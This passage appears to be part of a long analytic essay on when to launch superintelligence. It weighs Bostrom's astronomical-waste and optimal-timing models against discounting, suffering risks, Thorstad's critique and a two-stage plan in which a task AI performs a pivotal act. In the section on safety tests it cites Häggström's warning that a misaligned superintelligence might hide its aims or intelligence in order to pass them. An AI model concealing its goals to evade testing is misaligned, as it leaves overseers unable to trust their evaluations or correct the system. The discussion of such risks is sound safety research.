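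Discounting weakens the case for delay far more. If we value each year's good 1 per cent less than the same good a year earlier, delaying the whole future by fifty years removes 39 per cent of its present value, and almost no gain in safety could make up for that. Even at 0.1 per cent, a year's delay loses a thousandth of the future's value, a million times Bostrom's figure of a billionth, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only ten years of delay. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting. His claim that the waste is huge can, but his exchange rate between delay and risk holds only if the discount rate is no more than about a billionth a year.

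Much therefore depends on whether future lives should count for less because they come later. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, reviews the usual reasons for discounting. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because later generations will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to happiness itself. People may prefer one treat now to two later, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when other people receive a benefit. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the future is a good reason to value it less, but the background risk already accounts for this, so adding it to a discount rate would count it twice. Most moral philosophers accept these arguments, but the table above is not useful to anyone who rejects them.

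### If the future contains great suffering

Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that the lives that delay prevents would be worth living. Most people think ordinary lives today are worth living, and a civilisation capable of settling the supercluster could surely arrange at least tolerable conditions. But it might not do so, just as people today mostly don't give farmed chickens better lives even though they could.

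Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks that even if human values shape our spread through space, it will more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. For someone whose first priority is preventing suffering, a delay might then do no harm or even be good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The suffering barely affects Bostrom's sum, because there are 10 billion happy beings for every unhappy one. But someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for a life of misery would still count 10²⁵ victims.

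According to the forum announcement of *The Case Against The Stars*, a book about the risks of suffering in space, people should not begin settling space until someone has demonstrated robust constraints that would limit that suffering. On this view, the burden of proof shifts from those who would delay settlement to those who would begin it.

The gain from delay alone would still be small in relative terms. If starting a year later removes a billionth of the good lives, it presumably removes only about a billionth of the bad ones too. The bigger change is in the value of lowering extinction risk. Doing so makes a vast future more likely, but as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, it often does nothing reliable to make that future better. So someone with this priority would judge the interim stage by whether it leads to a kinder AI, and a launch that is merely less likely to kill everyone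 could be worse than no launch. Tomasik would let others pursue their hopes for space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, and he encourages people to work on making such a future humane if it happens.

### Whether the end moves with the start

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" counts the loss from each second of delay as one second of a fully settled supercluster. That is the right amount only if civilisation will end on a fixed date, so that settling the supercluster a second later means having it for a second less.

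Ord treats the future as a curve that shows how much value there is at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole. Delaying everything by a year inserts one extra year like the present at the beginning and shifts the rest of the curve to the right. If the end date is fixed, the final year falls off the far end. The loss is therefore

**length of delay × (value per year at the end − value per year now)**.

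Suppose the final years of humanity's future are each a billion times as valuable as the present one. If the end date is fixed, a year's delay loses nearly a billion times the value of the present year. But if the delay also postpones the end by a year, humanity keeps its whole future and gains an extra year like the present, so the delay is slightly good, provided that the present is worth having.

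Humanity's end might come at a fixed time, such as when the stars burn out, or at a certain stage of development, when humanity invents a technology and destroys itself with it. In the second case, delaying all development by a year would also delay the end by a year. Ord concludes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know too little about how humanity will end to say that speeding up progress in general is good. He suggests looking for ways to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. An interim stage would do this by holding back autonomous AI while research on alignment and values continues.

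If civilisation ends at a fixed date, a delay loses the same amount however long the future is, but that amount is a smaller fraction of a longer future. Small red dwarf stars will burn for trillions of years. If civilisation lasts for a trillion years at a steady level, a one-year delay loses a trillionth of the total, instead of the billionth it would lose over a billion years. The larger loss then comes from galaxies moving out of reach, at one part in 5 billion a year.

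The extra year at the beginning is also another year in which something could go wrong. Ord's simple comparison leaves this out because it compares two known futures, but he notes that skipping a stretch of time might also skip its dangers. A delay adds dangers, which the background risk measures.

### Saving the stars for later

Bostrom treats starlight that falls on empty planets as permanently lost. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that an advanced civilisation might prefer to leave most of its energy unused for a very long time. They suggest that we see no aliens because the aliens are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool.

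The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen below the lowest temperature that empty space can reach, which is around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same joule of energy could then support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. On these figures, a civilisation that waited could do more computation with the mass of the Earth than it could by burning the whole observable universe now.

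An average star turns less than 0.07 per cent of its mass into energy over its whole life. If a later civilisation can convert matter into energy directly, the starlight that Bostrom counts as wasted is therefore a very small part of the energy it will eventually have. The expansion of space would still carry galaxies out of reach during a delay, so Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to spread out early, gather its materials and only then go dormant.

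Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claim that a civilisation would gain enormously by waiting for the universe to cool. The calculation behind that claim assumes that a civilisation must dump its waste heat into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of things at different temperatures, so a civilisation could instead erase its errors by letting heat flow from something hot to something cooler that it also controls. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how uneven the temperature of its matter is, and waiting for the background to cool does not increase that number. The civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it until everything was at the same temperature.

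This reply gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of matter early, because matter it does not control keeps losing usable energy. The dispute doesn't matter much for an interim stage, because the universe would barely cool during a delay of, say, fifty years. The figure for mass lost by stars is more relevant, because it suggests that a short delay wastes less energy than Bostrom's picture of empty rooms implies.

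### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's huge total requires humanity to survive for millions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who think existential risk is high now are often the ones least entitled to assume this. *High risk, low reward* (2023) contains a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected future is worth only

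(1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries like ours.

Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is then worth five more years like the present. Bostrom judged a one-percentage-point reduction to be worth a delay of 10 million years. If the stakes are this small, the deaths and poverty of the interim stage are no longer negligible by comparison, even on an impersonal view.

Later centuries could be much more valuable than ours, because a civilisation in space would be so much larger. In one version of the model, value grows with the square of time, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred of ours. Even then, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth less than five centuries like ours, because settling space is slow compared with how long humanity is likely to last. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about one in 5 billion,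 and even light crosses only about a tenth of the Milky Way in that time.

The astronomical stakes return if the present is a "time of perils", a period of high risk after which the risk soon becomes very low and stays so. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01 per cent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, even if the value of each century does not grow. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because technology created much of the present risk and future technology will be more powerful. He does not think people will become wiser fast enough to offset this, or that richer societies will necessarily spend enough on safety.

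But he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by putting one body in charge of managing every other risk. The task AI in the two-stage plan would have a similar job. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticises Thorstad's case against longtermism, argues that a benign superintelligence might neutralise other risks. It treats the arrival of superintelligence as a danger humanity faces only once, unlike an asteroid strike, which could happen in any century. Ord says that settling other planets would also help, because a disaster that ruins one planet need not reach the others, although wars and bad ideologies still might.

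Nobody has shown that any of this will work. *X-Risk Agnosticism*, another forum post, argues that nobody needs to, because constant high risk is only one possibility and a sensible person gives some weight to the others. Thorstad has conceded that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a short time of perils followed by great safety can make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He prefers to resist longtermism step by step, with each objection lowering the estimated value by some orders of magnitude. This seems a fair warning about the estimate, but it does less to weaken the case for waiting, because if the danger never passes, an early launch does not lead to a vast future either.

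### What follows for the interim stage

In the earlier hypothetical, a fifty-year wait cuts the launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent. With a background risk of 0.05 per cent a year, the wait raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points. Settling space fifty years later loses about 50 billionths of the future. On Bostrom's premises, the gain is roughly half a million times as large as the loss.

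With a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the same wait raises the chance of catastrophe by about 4 percentage points, which is as bad as 40 million years of delay. So an impersonal view that does not discount the future gives almost no reason to hurry in order to settle space sooner, but a very strong reason to care about what happens to the risk in the meantime. For total utilitarians, Bostrom reduces the question to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Another year of waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the launch risk by slightly more than that year's background risk.

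Waiting loses little only if the interim stage eventually ends in a launch. A stage that never ends could lose nearly everything, and even a 1 per cent chance of that would be as bad as waiting 10 million years.

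## How long people alive now should want to wait

Someone who cares only about people alive today has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who counts all possible future lives, since most of today's population will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how long such a person should want to wait. He compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will soon die without it. The operation might kill her, and a better surgeon might be available next year, but she could die before then. Bostrom writes about superintelligence in general, and the corresponding step in the two-stage plan is launching the value-aligned AI.

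### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers two choices, an immediate launch or none ever. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people alive now have another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone dies at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a launch risk of x, launching raises life expectancy if

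(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97 per cent. Most of this comes from curing ageing. If the AI could add only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if every year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now.

This does not show that people should accept a 97 per cent risk. A person with a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 96 per cent chance of immediate death has a life expectancy of 56 years, but few people with forty good years ahead would take that gamble. The model also ignores the option of launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom told a reader that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer opponents of AI who claim or imply that the risk must shorten our lives.

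The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer. If its value falls quickly, the planner should accept little risk. But the planner can tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because people would then be risking their lives to live longer.

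### Choosing a date

Each year of waiting gives researchers time to lower the launch risk, but some of the people who might have benefited die. Bostrom looks for the date that gives people alive now the most years on average, using four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the launch risk today.
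- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If the launch happens after t years, people alive now can expect to live another

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁**

years. The first term is the average time they live before the launch. In the second term, e^(−m₀t) is the share of them who survive until the launch, 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that it succeeds, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years that they then gain.

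At the best date, waiting a little longer would gain exactly as much as it loses. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero shows that this happens when the launch risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) = 0.0243 / 0.1304 ≈ 18.6 per cent.

At that level, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, and about 2 per cent of people would miss a successful launch by dying first. The best wait is the time that the risk takes to fall from p₀ to this level:

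t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The formula gives a wait of 0.7 years, or about eight months, if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If the risk starts below 18.6 per cent, people should want to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
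| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These are Bostrom's figures with one correction. He gives 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, but a reader who rebuilt the model noticed that it should be about 31.4, which matches the result of the formula.

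People alive now should want to wait longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety work goes very fast, a couple of years is enough. If it barely progresses, most of them would die before the risk fell much, so they should want to launch soon unless the risk is extreme.

The 1,400 years matter less here than in the first model. If people lived for ever after a successful launch, the 9.4-year wait would shrink only to 9.1 years. A failed launch and death before the launch would both deprive them of the same long life, so its length hardly affects how they should balance the two risks. The length matters more when the gain is small. If the AI added only 20 years of life, people should want to wait about 11 years at a starting risk of 20 per cent, and nearly 20 years at 50 per cent.

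### If fewer people die during the wait

A task AI that cured diseases would lower m₀ and so make waiting cheaper. Suppose it halved the death rate to 1/80. People should then hold out for a launch risk of 10 per cent instead of 18.6:

| Death rate during the wait | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 1/50 (a fifth fewer deaths) | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
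| 1/80 (half as many deaths) | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |

This assumes that the help arrives on the first day. Clinical trials make that unlikely, so a real task AI would lengthen the best wait by less, unless people could foresee its cures.

The model also probably overestimates how many people die during a short wait. Bostrom's rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the present world rate of 0.77 per cent. His rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years only by assuming that people of every age are equally likely to die in a given year. Most people alive now will die decades from now.

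With the present death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, the formula gives a wait of 11 years instead of eight months for a 20 per cent risk, and 20 years instead of 9.4 for a 50 per cent risk. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they grow old. The right waits lie between these and the original figures, so on a person-affecting view, people now alive should be considerably more patient than the original figures suggest, even without a task AI.

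### Discounting, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom tries valuing each year 3 per cent less than the one before. He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and finally assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lives. The table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

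| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | at once | 6.7 years |
| And caution about gambling | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting at first lengthens the wait, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. But if life after the launch is much better, an impatient person also wants it to start sooner. If life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

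However good life with a value-aligned AI would be, people who discount the future at 3 per cent a year should still wait if the risk is above about 34 per cent and falling by a tenth each year. Once the benefit is large enough, the decision depends only on their chance of living to enjoy it, discounted for the delay. Above that level of risk, safety work raises this discounted chance faster than deaths and discounting lower it.

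To account for caution about risk, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life adds less value than the last. The value of x years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, is proportional to x^0.74. He takes the exponent from health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives, which mostly lie between 0.65 and 0.85. People with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, as most of us would. But since 2^0.74 is about 1.67, they would accept a 39 per cent chance of immediate death for a 61 per cent chance of doubling those years. Anyone who finds that gamble too risky should want to wait longer than the model recommends.

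In the model, people this cautious should launch the AI when the risk that it kills everyone has fallen from 50 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

### An early burst of safety progress

The estimates so far are based on the risk falling at a steady rate, which Bostrom thinks is unlikely. Before anyone has a general AI, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess what a general one will be like. Once they have it, they can watch it in a closed environment, look for ways it might fail and use its abilities in their own research. He expects rapid progress at that point, then slower progress as they run out of easy problems.

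In his first scenario, the system already exists. The risk of launching it falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to 13.9 per cent after 3.6 months and 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. People should then launch, because further work would lower the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during the wait. The best wait is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, though the launch then carries a risk of about 26 per cent. If the risk starts at 80 per cent or more, the best wait is 6.3 years, until the end of the third period.

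These scenarios include discounting, caution and better lives after the launch, and they lead to the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a developer expects to need ten years to build the system, during which an initial risk of 20 per cent would fall by 5 per cent a year. If they could build it immediately, their best choice under the model would be to do so and then launch after 1.3 years, giving up ten years of slow progress to reach the fast progress sooner.

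That advice holds only if they can stop once they have built it. If a rival would launch a few weeks later, they could not use most of the burst and would have given up the slower progress for very little.

### When the world changes during the pause

The arrival of general AI might also change how dangerous it is to wait. People could use weaker AI to make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, and the race to build AI could start a war. If the death rate doubled to 1/20 during the pause, the best wait in the first scenario would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months if the risk is 20 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it is 80 per cent.

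At the other extreme, medicine might reduce the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch. People facing a 50 per cent risk should then wait 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if they discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3. Even if nobody died during the wait, a better life afterwards would still be a reason to launch eventually.

Bostrom describes a case close to what a helpful interim stage might offer. Suppose people became confident that within five years medicine would cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent. They could then reasonably wait fifty years for a very safe launch, because five years at the old rate and forty-five at a tenth of it carry the same risk of death from ageing as 9.5 years at the old rate.

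One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, though this could change the answer a lot. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible. Other readers brought up cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during the wait could still see what comes after. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone signs up for them.

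### Waiting for test results

People will probably not know the launch risk, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. The system is tested each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that moment.

A system with an 80 per cent risk passes such a test 20 per cent of the time, while one with a 5 per cent risk passes 95 per cent of the time. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely beforehand, a single pass would make it 83 per cent likely that the system was the safer one. But a pass hardly helps to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, since both systems would usually pass.

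Testing lets the decision-maker launch sooner if the system keeps passing and otherwise keep working, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the first scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In the second, where safety work in the third period goes twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, though the risk at launch rises slightly.

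This assumes that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. In the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or its intelligence. Such a system could be both the most dangerous and the most likely to pass the tests. Testing also helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when the system fails.

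### How well the model fits the two-stage plan

An interim stage resembles the pause in these later models because people already have a working general AI, are preparing a more dangerous launch, and can choose when it happens.

The model assumes that someone has that control. Bostrom points out that nobody can now set the date of superintelligence, because many companies and governments want different dates. Under the two-stage plan, the task AI removes the rivals and lets its operators set the date. The model leaves out the downsides of this step, including the danger that the task AI itself goes wrong and the danger of giving its operators so much power, so it can help in choosing the length of an interim stage but not in deciding whether to start one.

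The early burst of progress may not fit either, because it comes from studying the system that people are about to launch, and the task AI is a different system from the value-aligned AI. Experience with the first should help with the second, but the fastest progress might come only at the end of the interim stage, when researchers have a value-aligned AI to examine. Bostrom expects the best opportunities to run out in little more than a year, whereas Bensinger's estimate for CEV was decades.

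A background risk that could be decisive on an impersonal view has much less effect on how long people alive now should want to wait, because they are far more likely to die of something else. In the basic model, a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would raise m₀ from 2.5 to 2.7 per cent and shorten the wait from 9.4 to 8.8 years.

In the comments on his paper, Bostrom said that if people somehow became "both individually and collectively safe", a person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously. A successful and generous interim stage is meant to provide both. The task AI would make people collectively safe by preventing a disaster from rival AI, and its medical work would make them individually safe by helping them live long enough to see the second launch. If the operators used the AI only for the pivotal act, people would lack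 individual safety and have a much stronger reason to be impatient.

Another reader worried that the wait might never end. A calculation that gives a three-year wait now might give three years again next year, because it would again start with people who have 40 years left. In the basic model, the remaining wait next year is two years, because the launch risk will have fallen and people should launch when it reaches 18.6 per cent, whenever they do the calculation. The reader's worry would be justified if safety work stalled or if the people in charge kept changing their minds.

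### What people want besides long lives

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what people want, which a surgeon would ask about before operating. People want to live in a world they understand, and they want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

Bostrom answered that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated morality, like one party in a parliament. He does not endorse it as the whole truth, but wanted to see what it recommends by itself. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, most of which is already a mystery to them. He left the wish for humanity to survive for a separate analysis, which he might never write.

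People's concern for their parents and their concern for their children may cancel each other out, but nothing comparable offsets the wish for humanity to survive. A grandmother who wants people to exist in a thousand years has a reason to delay a dangerous launch, and she has no opposite wish about the distant past that would give her a reason to hurry.

Even a modest wish to make humanity's survival more likely greatly lengthens the best wait. One reader supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for this. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. The formula's eight-month wait is only slightly better than launching immediately, since it raises life expectancy by less than one year.

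Commenters disagreed about how many people have this wish. One cited low birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive could still live happily. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but it doesn't refute Habryka, because people can care less about future generations and still want them to exist.

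Habryka also argued that if earlier generations had followed this reasoning, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Under the first model, a tiny chance would not be worth taking, because a gamble on 1,400 years needs at least a 3 per cent chance of success to beat 40 ordinary years. But a 5 per cent chance would be worth taking, and humanity would be very unlikely to survive several generations of such gambles.

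People who accept a person-affecting view can take these wishes into account by counting everything that matters to people alive now, including what happens after they die. CEV does something similar, since the weight the AI gives to future people would depend on what present people would want on reflection. Nobody can ask the AI about this before launching it, but if it is being built to respect these wishes, it would be odd to ignore them when choosing the launch date.

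### Killing everyone, or killing a share of everyone

In the models, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 20 per cent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the launch risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader applied this to the first model and argued that if it is worth taking a 97 per cent risk of extinction so that everyone might live for 1,400 years, it should be equally worth killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live that long. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Yet someone who cares even slightly about future generations should think that risking extinction is worse, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild.

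Bostrom replied that the first model ignores fairness and much else, so nobody should treat it as a recommendation. He added that people may see a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop. They may also object to a result in which a few people live for centuries and the rest die, even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance.

The reader answered that the problem remains in the timing model. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under that model is when the risk reaches 32 per cent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is a reason to find the reader's lottery worse, but it doesn't make the gamble with extinction any better. Anyone who gives some weight to humanity's survival should wait until the risk is lower than the formula requires.

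Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. Some readers pointed out that survivors might live in servitude or suffer something worse than death. If every failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one is good, the basic model's acceptable risk would halve to about 9 per cent, and the wait for a 20 per cent risk would grow from eight months to a little over seven years.

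### Consent and the use of the model in policy

Häggström objects most strongly to the absence of consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. He expects that most ordinary people would think you were mad if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Telling them that they really want the gamble would be a kind of paternalism he rejects.

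Bostrom told Kulveit that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that calculating the risks can help her make it. He thought one could study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. But a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while a launch would risk the lives of people who refused. The analogy therefore supports asking the people whose lives would be at risk.

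Asking people whether to launch would do them little harm by the model's own standards. Suppose the risk started at 50 per cent and people spent an extra year, after the best date, debating and voting on the launch. Their life expectancy of about 910 years would fall by only a little over one year, because safety work would continue during the debate. At the model's death rate, about 2.5 per cent of them would die in that year, which is a real loss but a small one compared with what they are deciding.

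Häggström also calls the paper's restriction to a person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, when challenged, say that he was only working from an assumption. Häggström thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future generations. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as general support for going faster. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying "on message".

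Bostrom says in the paper that his models do not imply any particular policy. He also gives many reasons why a real pause could turn out worse than an ideal one. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military, and chips might keep improving, so AI would leap dangerously ahead once the pause ended. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He therefore prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on safety work, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. A pivotal act would prevent research from moving elsewhere, but it would also remove the competitor whose arrival ends the pause, and those who carried it out would hold the kind of power he worries about.

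Häggström feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to move even faster. Later in 2026, Amodei instead called for a slowdown. He still opposed a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is short even compared with the waits in Bostrom's later models. In the first scenario, that much work would lower a 20 per cent risk to between 15 and 16 per cent, and under the model people should continue for over a year more. Such a short wait would suit a risk of about 3 per cent when the system first exists, since a 5 per cent risk already calls for 3.6 months. The two proposals differ in purpose, since Amodei's wait would apply before each big step and Bostrom's pause comes once,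 before the final launch. Four of Amodei's waits would total eight months to a year.

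## What a more careful second stage buys

A longer interim stage could prevent two failures. The value-aligned AI might kill everyone at launch, or it might work as intended and leave everyone alive but permanently lock in the wrong values. Bostrom's models cover only the risk of death, because they treat every successful launch as equally good. The danger of wrong values may be greater, but it is harder to estimate how much waiting would reduce it, since even a century of moral debate might not make people wiser.

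### How long to wait for a safer launch

Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive both the wait and the launch. If h is the background risk and p(t) is the launch risk after t years of safety work, then

**chance of survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))**

Here e^(−ht) is the chance that no catastrophe happens before the launch, and 1 − p(t) is the chance that the launch succeeds. The slope of this curve is e^(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))], where −p′(t) is the amount by which another year of work would lower the launch risk. The slope is zero, and the chance of survival highest, when

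**−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h**

So people should keep working while the yearly gain in launch safety, divided by the current chance of success, is larger than the background risk. They should launch when the two are equal. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, this happens when it reaches h / (h + r), after a wait of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h + r) / h]

If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year (so r is about 0.105), and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 0.001 / 0.106, or about 0.9 per cent. That takes 29 years.

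| Wait | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| 100 years | almost 0 | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The exact launch date matters little. Launching nine years early or eleven years late loses less than one percentage point, while launching immediately loses 16 points.

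In Bostrom's basic model, people alive now should want to launch the same system after eight months, at a risk of 18.6 per cent. If people lived for ever after a successful launch, his threshold would be m₀ / (m₀ + r), which is the rule above with the yearly death rate, m₀, in place of the background risk. He uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent, 25 times the background risk in this example. Someone who dies in the tenth year of the wait loses everything the launch could have given them, but humanity can still have its future. At Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.8 billion people would die during the 29-year wait, and the rule above does not count their deaths.

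The best wait also depends on how safe the task AI has made the world, and it grows by about 22 years with each tenfold cut in the background risk. At a risk of 1 per cent a year the best wait is 8 years, and at 0.01 per cent it is 51. Ord puts the extinction risk from natural causes below about 1 in 1,000 per century, since humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries. If only natural risks remained, the best wait would be at least 73 years. By then the launch risk would have to be around 1 in 10,000, and it is doubtful that anyone could make a new kind of mind that safe, or know that they had.

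But a risk that nobody can remove hardly changes how long it is best to wait. If 3 of the 20 percentage points of risk were permanent and the rest fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would still be about 28 years, though the chance of surviving both would drop to 93 per cent.

The operators might decide when to launch based on the risk to their own rule rather than humanity's background risk. Suppose they see a 1 per cent yearly chance of a coup or war that would end their rule but not humanity. They would then launch after 8 years, with a launch risk of 8.7 per cent, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 91 per cent instead of 96.

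### How values could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they died, their heirs wanted other things, new technology changed how people lived, and rebels or foreign armies overthrew their regimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that general AI could remove nearly all of these obstacles. They think an institution that ran on AI and faced no serious military rival could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

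*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant power might do this. The government would train an AI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, put that AI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. The working copies' values might drift as they kept learning, so the government could restart the original and have it judge the others, much as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

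Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. Change may still be physically possible, so this includes a dictator who could reform at any time but never will. They make a claim about what is feasible and leave open how many people would want to lock anything in. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years of bad values would still be very bad.

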